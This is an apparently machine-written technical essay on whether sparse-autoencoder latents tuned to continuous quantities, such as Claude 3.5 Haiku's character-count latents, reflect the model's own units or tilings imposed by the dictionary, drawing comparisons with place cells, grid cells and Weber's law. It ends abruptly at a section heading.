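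According to *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), the best fields on a circle are truncated cosines when the number of units grows without limit, and a direction with a threshold gives the same shape. In practice, the manifold need not be perfectly symmetric. The algorithm in *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) learned fields that tile rabbit-like shapes and rings with unevenly spread points.

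On a circle, the objective determines the shape of the fields but not where their peaks lie, because rotating all the fields by the same angle gives an equally good solution.

This theorem supports two of the competing views. It gives a reason to expect tiles from a dictionary with non-negative activations, and an equally good reason to expect tuned units among a network's own neurons if those neurons preserve similarity. It applies to SAEs only by analogy, because they are trained for reconstruction and sparsity.

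### Place fields from images

An experiment with images comes closer to the SAE case. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on views from four simulated environments. Nobody gave the networks the position from which each view came, and the images arrived in random order. One group of networks only had to reconstruct the images. The other had the additional penalty

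$$\frac{\lambda}{mn}\,\bigl\|I_n - Z^{\top}Z\bigr\|_F,$$

where $Z$ contains the activities of $n$ units for a batch of $m$ images. This pushes different units toward being active on different images.

Many units fired almost everywhere without the penalty, whereas most units trained with it had one or two compact place fields, much like cells in a rat's hippocampus. A linear decoder could recover position equally well from both groups, so the penalty changed the tuning of single units without changing the amount of information about position in the population.

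The training data also affected where the units' fields fell. Amil and colleagues repeated the experiment with sound waves, and the fields tiled the range of frequencies. When they drew more of the training samples from around 45 Hz, the fields clustered there.

These results show that an autoencoder can develop tuned units when nothing in its input has the same tuning, since no pixel responds like a place cell. They don't rule out tuned units in a trained language model, which could be under similar pressures during its own training, roughly as Amil and colleagues propose for the hippocampus. Unlike standard SAEs, Amil and colleagues' networks learn directly from images and penalize shared activity, which the team found more reliable than penalizing total activity. The units also did not preserve the similarities between inputs, so the theorem about similarity-preserving networks can't explain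 their place fields.

### Untrained transformers

Another control is to train SAEs on the activations of a transformer with the same design but random weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that automatic interpretability scores were similar whether the transformer was random or trained. Those scores measure how well a short description predicts a latent's activity, not how the latent is tuned to a continuous quantity, so the result is more a reason for caution about the scores than evidence about tuning curves.

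The same comparison would be useful for line position. A transformer with random weights still receives the tokens in order, and its attention heads average over earlier tokens, so its activations could vary smoothly with a token's position in the text. If its SAEs also contained hill-shaped position latents, finding such latents in a trained model would not be evidence that the model had learned to count.

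If tuned latents instead appeared only in the trained model, training must have produced the curve, or at least made it much clearer, but the dictionary could still have divided that curve into tiles.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If larger dictionaries split a curve into ever finer tiles, as they do with a bare circle, the tiles are unlikely to be the model's own units. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues instead found that the count latents had similar receptive fields across crosscoder sizes, and that the pattern of similarities between the latents' decoder directions was also fairly consistent.

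They suggest that the start of the curve anchors the positions of the latents. Counts can't go below one, so some latent has to cover that end. Once its position and the widths of the fields are set, the next latent has to be a certain distance further along, and the same applies to each latent after that.

This hypothesis is plausible, but it explains the agreement even if the model doesn't use the tiles. The end of the curve is a property of the data, and the widths follow from how the curve bends and where the encoder's threshold lies. Unlike points on a bare circle, Haiku's count is noisy, which could explain why larger dictionaries don't use finer tiles.

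Three latents respond to the same counts, 20 to 45, but respond differently to line width. Gurnee and colleagues regard them as a case of feature splitting, in which several specialised latents together cover what one broader latent would. So the agreement is limited, because the tiling appears to be stable along the count but the number of latents at each count can vary. If one treats count and width together as a surface, its tiles are not canonical.

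Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, have a more optimistic account of dictionary size. They assume that a representation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" directions. Under further assumptions, they prove that a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every atom $i$ for which

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom is active, the sum covers all atoms less common than the $m$ most common ones, and $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

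The test used TopK SAEs on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same collections shared at most 15%.

Their account can also explain some feature splitting. A medium-sized dictionary may replace a general latent with several specific ones, and a larger dictionary can then recover the general latent alongside them. Peng and colleagues saw this with latents for words beginning with "a", although the dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents at once. The three overlapping Haiku latents look like another case, with one general and two specific.

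It is much less clear that the 70% figure applies to tiles. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. If four latents are evenly spaced on a plain circle, every direction on it is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.707. Two such tilings would therefore count as a perfect match even if their peaks were completely different. A curve with ripples would be a stricter test, because directions along it become dissimilar faster.

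The proof doesn't cover tiles either, because it assumes that the features active together can take every combination of strengths. Neighbouring latents on a circle of fixed radius can't do this, since wherever both are active, the activation of one determines that of the other.

Peng and colleagues think manifolds are compatible with atomic features, because correlations between the features' activities are enough to produce a manifold. They found small sets of latents that recover the manifolds of dates and colours. In the opposite account, a real curve comes first and the dictionary divides it. A few latents should be able to rebuild the curve under either account, so the finding doesn't favour one over the other. Peng and colleagues also leave for future work tests on the residual stream, where most research on tuned latents takes place.

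### Dictionaries of different types

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs with different encoders and settings, all trained on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They used optimal transport, which pairs up two collections with the least total mismatch. The decoder directions aligned only weakly. The latents' activations on random text aligned slightly better, and their activations on inputs from one manifold aligned strongly. They conclude that the geometry is consistent across SAEs, although the individual latents differ.

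The result fits their view, but the strong alignment is partly expected. Inputs from one manifold differ mainly in one quantity, so the activations of any latents that respond to them will depend on that quantity. Two families could still look similar even if their peaks were in different places. The directions may also be somewhat better aligned than the result suggests, because the comparison included SpaDE, whose learned points aren't directions.

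This doesn't contradict what Gurnee and colleagues found. They compared dictionaries of one type on one quantity, where agreement should be easiest to get.

How much two training runs agree also depends on the type of SAE. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured this on GPT-2 Small by training each type several times from different random seeds. The table gives the results with about 32 latents active at a time. DCS and MCC both measure agreement between seeds.

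| Type of SAE | Variance explained | DCS | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TopK | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MP-SAE | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the same language model's activations about equally well, but the ReLU SAEs agree with one another much more than the Matryoshka SAEs do, so the difference comes from the method. The ranking of methods also depends on the score. MP-SAE, which selects its active latents one at a time, ranks second on one score and last on the other.

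*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to find approximately the same directions and activations, apart from the order and signs of the latents. An SAE trained on a uniform circle isn't identifiable by this standard, because sliding all the tiles changes more than their order or signs. The paper also notes that activations often differ between runs even where the directions look stable. Bhalla and colleagues found the reverse on single manifolds, so a claim that dictionaries agree means little unless we know what was compared and on which inputs.

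### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two dictionaries with the same objective share the activations they reconstruct and the loss they minimize, as well as the model's code. If that loss has a single best solution, every successful training run will find it, whether or not the model uses it.

Principal component analysis gives the same axes every time on the same data, apart from their signs, but nobody takes this as evidence that a model computes with its principal components. Perfect agreement between SAEs would likewise show only that the problem has a stable answer. Agreement between SAEs trained on different text, as Peng and colleagues found, is stronger evidence because it removes shared training text as a possible cause, but the shared objective could still produce the agreement.

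Disagreement between dictionaries can be more informative than agreement. If two dictionaries reconstruct a curve equally well but their latents peak in different places, at most one of them can match the model's own units. If different training seeds produce tilings at every possible offset, a researcher has no reason to choose one tiling over another.

### A stronger test

A better test would use a circular quantity, since a circle has no endpoints to fix where the tiles fall. The days of the week are unsuitable because the model may represent them as seven separate states. Clock times are a problem because their digits jump at midnight, although time is continuous.

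The orientation of curves in InceptionV1 would be a good test case. Researchers can draw equal numbers of curves at every angle, and the preferred orientations of the network's ten curve-detecting neurons are already known. They could train several types of SAE, each from many seeds, and record the orientation at which each latent peaks. Comparing peaks avoids the problem with cosine similarity. The three leading explanations predict different results.

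| Change | Only the objective matters | The spread of the data anchors the tiles | The network's units anchor the tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Peaks slide freely | Peaks stay | Peaks stay |
| New type of SAE | Peaks slide, and widths may change | Peaks stay near the same anchors | Peaks stay near the neurons' orientations |
| More examples of some angles | Widths or spacing may change | Peaks move toward those angles | Peaks stay |

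If each run had eight evenly spaced peaks and the whole set could rotate to any angle, a peak in one run would be 11 degrees from the nearest peak in another on average, and 22.5 at most. To check whether the real peaks cluster more closely across runs than this, the researchers could rotate each run's whole set of peaks by a random angle and repeat the comparison many times.

Peaks could also stay in place for reasons unrelated to the neurons. Horizontal and vertical lines are special in a grid of pixels, and a dictionary might tend to place peaks where the curve bends sharply. Because the ten neurons are unevenly spaced, their influence is easier to distinguish from that of the grid.

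Researchers could test the anchoring hypothesis for character counts with a simpler experiment, training new dictionaries on line-wrapped text after removing every token with a count below 20. If the start of the line anchors the tiles, the latent with the lowest peak should settle near 20 and the other peaks should shift with it. If the peaks above 20 stay where they were, something else in the activations must fix their positions.

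## Whether the responses are local or periodic

Comparing where latents peak makes sense only if each latent has a single peak. The count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to have one, but other measurements of the same representation show a more complicated pattern. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average response of each of their 150 probes against the true count. Each response fell away from its maximum and then rose again further out. Similarly, the decoder directions of neighbouring latents are similar, those of more distant latents have negative cosine similarities, and those of still more distant latents have positive similarities again.

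Gurnee and colleagues call these secondary rises and dips ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillation around a sharp peak.

### Narrow peaks in few dimensions

Ringing appears when narrowly tuned vectors have to fit into a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues show this with 150 vectors of length one, arranged around a circle so that the sequence has no ends. Each vector should be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, which is easy in 150 dimensions. The matrix of similarities then has the entries

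$$X_{jk} = f(j-k),$$

where $f$ has one narrow peak. Every row is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always Fourier modes, the sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles around the circle.

The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For a smooth, narrow peak these are the slowest waves: a constant, a sine and cosine with one cycle, and a sine and cosine with two. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between two vectors' positions on the circle, so that one count is 2.4 degrees. If the peak is very narrow, the five eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the similarity becomes

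$$g(\varphi) = \tfrac15\,(1 + 2\cos\varphi + 2\cos 2\varphi).$$

| Counts apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The original similarity was zero almost everywhere away from the peak. A sum of these five waves can't stay at zero, because it can equal zero at no more than four points on the circle. Keeping the peak narrow therefore causes ringing, a second rise that a broader peak could avoid. For example, the function $(1+\cos\varphi)^2/4$ uses the same waves and falls steadily to zero, but its peak is about 1.5 times as wide at half its height.

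Haiku shows the same trade-off. Over its first few layers, the similarities between probes become more sharply peaked, which should help the model estimate the count, but the secondary peaks also rise. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings in its similarities, even though the simulation didn't involve selecting eigenvectors. Representations of row and column numbers in text tables also show ringing.

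A negative dip is not enough to identify ringing, because a plain circle also produces one. Its similarity is $\cos\varphi$, which falls steadily to −1 on the opposite side. A second rise before that point requires a higher-frequency wave.

### The same code as peaks or waves

Each count in the five-dimensional example has five coordinates, one for each wave. The table shows that vectors 30 or 60 counts apart are perpendicular, so the vectors for five counts spaced 30 apart can serve as axes instead. Along each of these axes, the coordinate is a hump centred on one count, with ringing on both sides. A rotation turns the waves into humps and leaves every distance unchanged, as in Kriegeskorte and Wei's argument about tuning curves. The geometry of this code therefore doesn't determine whether it is local or periodic.

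Haiku's real count curve is close to this construction. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier modes explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for their number. The fit is good considering that a line has two ends and that the fields widen at larger counts. Wave-like components arise whenever similarity depends mainly on the distance between two values, so the fit doesn't show that Haiku computes with waves.

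Karkada and colleagues derive such components from text statistics. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the waves complete fractional numbers of cycles. Plotting one component against another should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two oscillations of different frequencies. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia contain these curves. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. On a sphere the waves become spherical harmonics, which explains the spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects in language models.

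The theory also shows that a curve can have ripples without ringing. If an embedding keeps all the waves, the faster ones give the curve ripples. But the dot product of two years then matches their co-occurrence statistic, which only declines as the years get further apart, so the similarities have no second peak. Ringing appears when the embedding loses the faster waves.

### How a threshold hides the secondary peaks

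The encoder's threshold is a likely reason that the latents' tuning curves have only one hump even though the decoders ring. Suppose a latent's encoder points at one count in the five-dimensional example, so that its dot product with the input is $g$. A ReLU with a threshold of zero removes the negative dips, leaving a main field that extends 30 counts on either side and a small second hump between 60 and 90 counts away. A threshold just above 0.20 also removes the second hump and leaves a single field of nearly 25 counts on either side.

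The tuning curve looks entirely local after the threshold, although the encoder's direction responds to the whole circle. Researchers could check this for the Haiku latents by plotting the encoder's dot product against the count before applying the threshold. If the dot product rises a second time far from the peak, the threshold makes the tuning curve look local. If it doesn't, training has produced an encoder direction that avoids the second rise, which is possible because encoder and decoder directions can differ.

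Ringing also appears in the scores that attention heads compute when they compare the count with the line width. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model is robust to the weaker matches because the softmax, which converts scores into attention weights, favours the highest scores.

### Latents that fire every ten years

Some latents are periodic even after the threshold. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 199 short prompts that each stated a year, and most of their SAEs contained latents for the year's final digit, along with others that marked the decade. The peaks of a final-digit latent come exactly ten years apart because people write years in base ten. They are not caused by ringing, which produces secondary peaks that are lower than the main one and whose spacing depends on the shape of the curve.

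Periods of ten are very common in representations of numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested, and in much simpler word embeddings. Even the counts of each number in the training text have these periods, presumably because round numbers are more common.

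A strong wave doesn't guarantee that anything can read the final digit from the representation. Write a number as $n = 10m + r$, where $r$ is its final digit, and suppose that a model represents it by the single value

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

The term $Ar$ produces a wave of period 10 whose strength doesn't depend on $B$. Numbers with the same final digit form a tight cluster when $B$ is small, but as $B$ grows, the clusters spread out and overlap until no linear classifier can separate them well. Fu and colleagues saw this when they trained several networks on the same text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer, but linear probes recovered the final digit from the LSTM no better than chance. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

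A latent that fires only on years ending in 7 is better evidence of periodicity than a wave, because a single direction and a threshold are enough to separate 7 from the other digits. But Llama 3's tokenizer has single tokens only for numbers up to 999 and splits longer ones from the left, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, which is the final digit, so the latent may simply be detecting the token "7". Such a latent would have exactly the tuning curve they found, whether or not the model represents years periodically.

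The decade latents are harder to explain in this way because the model has to carry that information forward from the previous token, but that token, "198", already specifies the decade. The split into decades and digits could come from the tokenizer as easily as from a general strategy for representing time. Recording the activation a few words after the year, or spelling the year out in words, would help distinguish these explanations.

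### Why repeated fields are efficient

Whatever its origin, the combination is economical. Giving each of 200 years its own latent takes 200 latents. Ten latents for final digits and 20 for decades do the same job with 30. For $R$ years and a period of $p$, the number needed is about

$$p + \frac{R}{p},$$

which is smallest when $p$ is the square root of $R$. For 200 years that is about 14, which would save only one more latent. The disadvantage is that each year needs two active latents instead of one, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE may still benefit, because digit latents can also help reconstruct prices, ages and page numbers.

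The brain has a well-known periodic code of its own. Grid cells, found in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at many regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. They come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same spacing. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* uses a simple model in which a module with period $\lambda$ has $\lambda$ cells, one for each position within the period. The number of locations that the modules can tell apart is the least common multiple of their periods,

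$$L = \operatorname{LCM}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M),$$

which generally grows exponentially with the number of modules $M$. Three modules with periods of 5, 6 and 7 have 18 cells and distinguish 210 locations.

A single grid cell fires in many places, so its activity alone doesn't identify a location. *From A to Z* explains that combining cells with different spacings reduces this ambiguity, and that under certain assumptions the capacity is greatest when the spacings have no common factors. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* describes the result geometrically, as a low-dimensional manifold folded to fill much of the available space. Haiku's rippled count curve is a mild example of this folding.

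Noise can cause large errors in such a code. At location 0, all three modules in the example are at position 0. If the module with period 5 is wrong by one step, the combined pattern belongs to location 126. Adding a coarse code prevents such large jumps by identifying the right neighbourhood. The slow waves in Haiku's count curve can do this for the faster ones. At equal amplitude, a wave with two cycles moves twice as far per count as a wave with one, so it separates neighbouring counts better. The slower wave shows which half of the range the count is in.

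Models of the hippocampus also show how local fields can come from periodic inputs. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) trained a network on what a simulated animal would see as it moved. The network first developed a distributed, grid-like representation of position, which a sparse coding step then turned into local place fields. An SAE may do something similar with a rippled curve. *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* notes that models which add up grid inputs often leave secondary fields in a sixfold pattern that real place cells lack. A latent with a low threshold would similarly keep a second hump.

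Local responses can also be converted into periodic ones. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, model grid cells with a network that takes place-like cells as input and performs something close to principal component analysis. A stage with local fields can therefore come before or after one with periodic fields.

### Wider fields at larger counts

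The fields of Haiku's count latents widen as the count grows, and so do those of the probes. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to how brains represent number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* reports that in people, monkeys and crows, neurons tuned to the number of dots in an image have broader tuning curves if they prefer larger numbers. Brain scans in *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* show the same trend in every participant. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* reports that the area of cortex preferring a number also shrinks as the number increases from one to five, for both sights and sounds.

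These findings fit Weber's law, which holds that the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed fraction of the quantity. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 should barely be able to tell 100 from 120. Alipour, James and colleagues write in *Self-supervised learning of scale-invariant neural representations of space and time* that tuned cells follow this law only if the width of each field is proportional to its preferred value and the preferred values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

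Haiku's latents probably don't meet these conditions. The two latents in the aluminum example have fields centred near 45 and 55 characters, a ratio of 1.22. At that ratio, covering counts from 1 to 150 would take 26 latents, but the family has only ten. Both fields are about 20 characters wide, but under Weber's law the second would be about 24. These ranges are too approximate for an exact test, but Gurnee and colleagues describe the widths as "slowly dilating".

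The widening may also come from the way Haiku counts. Its first-layer attention heads multiply the number of tokens since the line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. If each token left a small independent error, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens. A line four times as long would have twice the error, compared with four times the error under Weber's law. Measuring all ten widths would show which pattern fits better.

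Place cells may be a closer comparison than number cells, because a character count is also a distance from a landmark. When an animal can't rely on sight, its place fields widen with distance from the boundary. Alipour and colleagues reproduced this with an autoencoder whose inputs decayed exponentially with distance at many different rates. None of the inputs had a peak, but the hidden units developed place fields that widened in line with Weber's law. This worked best when each hidden unit connected only to nearby inputs and all the units shared the same weights. Ordinary SAEs have neither constraint, so there is less reason to expect their latents to follow Weber's law exactly.

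*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 26 written numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the later half of every model's layers, the distances between representations followed the ratios of the numbers better than their differences. The models' behaviour was less consistent. To compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama and Qwen needed differences of roughly 20% and 18%, similar to people, though both estimates are very uncertain. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. The predicted loss of precision at larger numbers appeared only in Llama.

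Cacioli suggests that text statistics could produce the logarithmic geometry, since small numbers are much more common than large ones. Small character counts are also more common, because every full line passes through 10 characters and only long ones reach 140. A representation that represented common values more finely would have wider tuning curves at large values, even without the limits on energy or firing rate that constrain a brain.

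### Latents tuned to two variables

In neuroscience, a cell has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one variable. Bhalla and colleagues found mixed selectivity among colour latents in Llama, where about 900 colour codes lie on a bowl-shaped surface. Hue varies around the bowl, and lightness is the second dimension.

A latent on such a surface will usually respond to both. Let $h$ be the hue, and suppose that lightness sets a radius $\rho$, so that a colour lies at $(\rho\cos h,\ \rho\sin h,\ \rho^2)$. A latent with the encoder direction $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$ and a threshold of 0.6 has the activation

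$$f = \max(0,\ 0.8\rho\cos h + 0.6\rho^2 - 0.6).$$

At $\rho = 1$ the latent responds to hues within 90 degrees of its preferred hue. At $\rho = 0.6$ the range is only 37 degrees, and the response is much weaker. A tuning curve for hue alone averages over the mixture of lightnesses the researcher sampled, so its width depends on the sample as well as the latent.

The Haiku latents that also depend on line width are one example of mixed selectivity, and Gurnee and colleagues found a clearer one near the end of the model. Some latents there are active only when the likely next token is longer than the space left on the line. Others are active when the token would just fit. In a plot of space left against token length, the first type covers the region on one side of a diagonal and the second covers a band along it. Both types depend on the difference between the two lengths, which is useful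 for deciding whether to break a line, so they have no preferred pair of lengths. A radial basis function of the two lengths would instead cover a round patch centred on one pair, and covering the band would take many such patches.

### What is left of the radial basis function

Ringing is compatible with a radial basis function if distance is measured between activation vectors. In the five-dimensional example, the vectors for counts 75 apart are closer together (a distance of 1.26) than those for counts 44 apart (1.58). The response rises again because the curve comes back towards its starting point.

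If distance means the difference between two counts, the radial description holds only after the threshold. Each of Haiku's count latents then has one smooth hump, and their sum reconstructs the curve, as in a radial basis function network. The humps differ in width. Stretching the count axis could make the widths equal, but this would reveal little about the model because it would work for almost any ordered family of humps. Final-digit latents can be radial only if the ten digits are arranged in a circle, and the latents that compare two lengths are not radial in those lengths.

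A latent with a local tuning curve doesn't necessarily have a local effect. The threshold limits when the latent is active, but the match between its decoder direction and the vectors for other counts still rises and falls with distance. In the five-dimensional example, adding the vector for count 40 to an activation raises the match with count 115 by a fifth as much as the match with count 40, and lowers the match with count 84 by a quarter as much. An experimenter who turns up one count latent may therefore change the model's evidence for counts at which that latent is never active.

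## What later layers read, single latents or the whole curve

How much such side effects matter depends on what later layers read from the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a character count to a line break. The most important step happens in attention heads whose weights they could examine directly.

### Comparing the count with the width

An attention head multiplies the residual stream at the current token by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the residual stream at each earlier token by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and higher scores mean that the head copies more from that earlier token. Let $\gamma(c)$ be the vector for a count of $c$ at the current token, and let $\omega(k)$ be the vector for a line width of $k$, which Haiku stores at the last line break. Together they contribute

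$$S(c,k) = (W_Q\gamma(c))\cdot(W_K\omega(k)) = \gamma(c)^{\top}M\,\omega(k), \qquad M = W_Q^{\top}W_K.$$

Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, have a matrix $M$ that makes this score highest when the width is slightly larger than the count. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues passed the 150 count probes, along with 150 probes they trained for the width, through a boundary head's matrices. The matrices twisted one curve relative to the other, which produced the offset between width and count.

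For a simple version, put the counts and the widths on the same circle, with 2 degrees per character, and let $M$ turn the widths back by 10 degrees. The score is then

$$S(c,k) = \cos\bigl(2°\,(k-c-5)\bigr).$$

For lines of 50 characters, the score peaks at a count of 45. It is 0.995 at a count of 42 and 0.64 at a count of 20. The same matrix works for every width because the score depends only on the difference between width and count.

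This would not work if each quantity lay along a single line, because the score would then be proportional to $c \times k$, which keeps rising with the count and has no peak where the two are close. A curve works only if one matrix can slide every point along it by the same amount. In the five-dimensional example of ringing, that matrix is a rotation that turns the slower pair of waves by 2.4 degrees per count and the faster pair by 4.8. Most rippled curves, including those from the simulation of points on a sphere, have no such matrix, but Haiku's curve does.

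### The same step as a table of weights

Now suppose that latents rebuild both curves. Count latent $i$ has activation $f_i(c)$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and width latent $j$ has activation $g_j(k)$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{e}_j$. Replacing each curve with its sum of latents gives

$$S(c,k) = \sum_i\sum_j f_i(c)\,V_{ij}\,g_j(k), \qquad V_{ij} = \mathbf{d}_i^{\top}M\,\mathbf{e}_j.$$

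Researchers call $V_{ij}$ a virtual weight because it describes an interaction between two latents but isn't stored anywhere in the model. The two forms agree because $M$ is linear, so multiplying a sum by $M$ gives the same result as multiplying each part by $M$ and adding the results.

This is easy to check with the four latents that rebuild a circle exactly, one for each half of each axis. A count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees, so each activates two latents.

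| Count latent | Width latent | Product of activations | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 0.103 | 0.174 | 0.018 |
| 0° | 180° | 0.018 | −0.985 | −0.018 |
| 90° | 90° | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| 90° | 180° | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.030 |

The contributions add up to 0.995, the score that the rotation gave.

Any other set of latents, or a set of perpendicular axes, that rebuilt the two curves would give the same total score with a different table of weights. If each curve lies in six dimensions, the 100 virtual weights between ten count latents and ten width latents all follow from 36 numbers. The head's softmax receives only the total score, so nothing after it can depend on how a researcher divided that score among latents.

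Linear dependence among the decoder directions is an even simpler reason to doubt that attention heads read the latents one by one. If ten decoder directions lie in a six-dimensional space, there are at least four independent ways to change the ten activations without changing the residual stream or anything the model does with it.

A later layer would need its own nonlinearity, matched to a latent's threshold, to read that particular latent. An MLP neuron with a similar input direction could provide one, and some transcoder latents in Gemma match neurons in this way. The attention heads that compare count and width don't need a matching nonlinearity.

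### Heads that have tuning curves

The output of one boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain in the line. Gurnee and colleagues examined three such heads in one layer, and the first produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The other two use different offsets, so their attention to the line break peaks at different distances from the end of the line. Together, the three heads' response curves cover the range of characters remaining. Haiku has several such sets in different layers, usually of about three heads each.

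Each head's output lies almost along a single direction. If $r$ is the number of characters remaining, $a_h(r)$ is the strength of head $h$'s output and $\mathbf{v}_h$ is its direction, then the set writes approximately

$$\sum_h a_h(r)\,\mathbf{v}_h.$$

The heads' outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions, with the values evenly spaced along it. No single head separates all the values, but where one head's output hardly changes, another's changes quickly.

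This is the clearest population code in the mechanism, and its tuned units are attention heads rather than latents or MLP neurons. The strengths $a_h(r)$ are part of the model's own computation, and the softmax provides the nonlinearity. Latents trained on the result may not match the three heads.

Heads also build the character count. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for $s$ tokens, then spreads its attention over up to $r_{\max}$ recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of about $4s$ characters, at four per token. Once it stops attending to the line break, the line must be at least $s + r_{\max}$ tokens long, and its estimate rises to about $4(s + r_{\max})$. For example, a head with $s = 4$ and $r_{\max} = 8$ would raise its estimate from 16 to 48 characters, before any correction for long or short tokens.

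On its own, such a head writes close to a ray. Its output is a weighted average of its inputs after a linear map, so it can't add much curvature that the inputs lack. Several heads with different values of $s$ can add curvature together, because their outputs change at different points along the line and in different directions. Heads in the second layer receive a representation of the count that is already curved, and they sharpen it.

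Gurnee and colleagues tested this account's prediction about unusual text. Some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction most were mainly code symbols, which also tended to draw more of the heads' attention away from the line break. The experiment is good evidence that these heads matter, but it doesn't favour either description of what they read.

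### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the model, Haiku has to compare the space remaining, $i$, with the length of the likely next token, $j$. The average activations for these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both curves bend only moderately. If they were straight, with perpendicular directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, the combined vector would be $i\mathbf{u} + j\mathbf{v}$, and a single dot product would give the answer:

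$$(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})\cdot(i\mathbf{u}+j\mathbf{v}) = i-j.$$

A negative result means the token is too long for the line. In the aluminum example, 8 characters are left and the word needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the result is −2 and the line should break.

Gurnee and colleagues found a flat boundary that separates the two cases in the averages, then tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it scored a random token before a line break higher than a random token elsewhere 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because the test used the word that actually followed, which Haiku may not have predicted.

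Two roughly straight quantities and one threshold are enough for this step, probably because the range is short, so it needs neither tiles nor much of a curve. The result shows that the decision is easy to read from the activations, but not that Haiku uses this particular boundary. Words made of several tokens must need something more.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the count subspace matters, Gurnee and colleagues removed it from the residual stream at one early layer by zeroing the activation along the count's leading principal components. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

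They also gave the model a false count. At the end of the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c.$$

They did this at three neighbouring layers, on the last two tokens, keeping the counts of the two tokens six characters apart. Replacing only the part of the average within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution for the number of characters remaining, in only two dimensions, also worked.

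These are strong results about where the count is, but they can't show whether the latents or the curve is the better unit. The decoders of the ten count latents rebuild the curve inside the same six-dimensional subspace, so removing the subspace removes all their contributions to the count at once. Substituting a count is also equivalent to resetting the whole family:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl(f_i(c)-f_i(42)\bigr)\mathbf{d}_i.$$

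Someone who believes in the latents and someone who believes in the curve would both predict that the line break moves.

### An addition circuit made of latents

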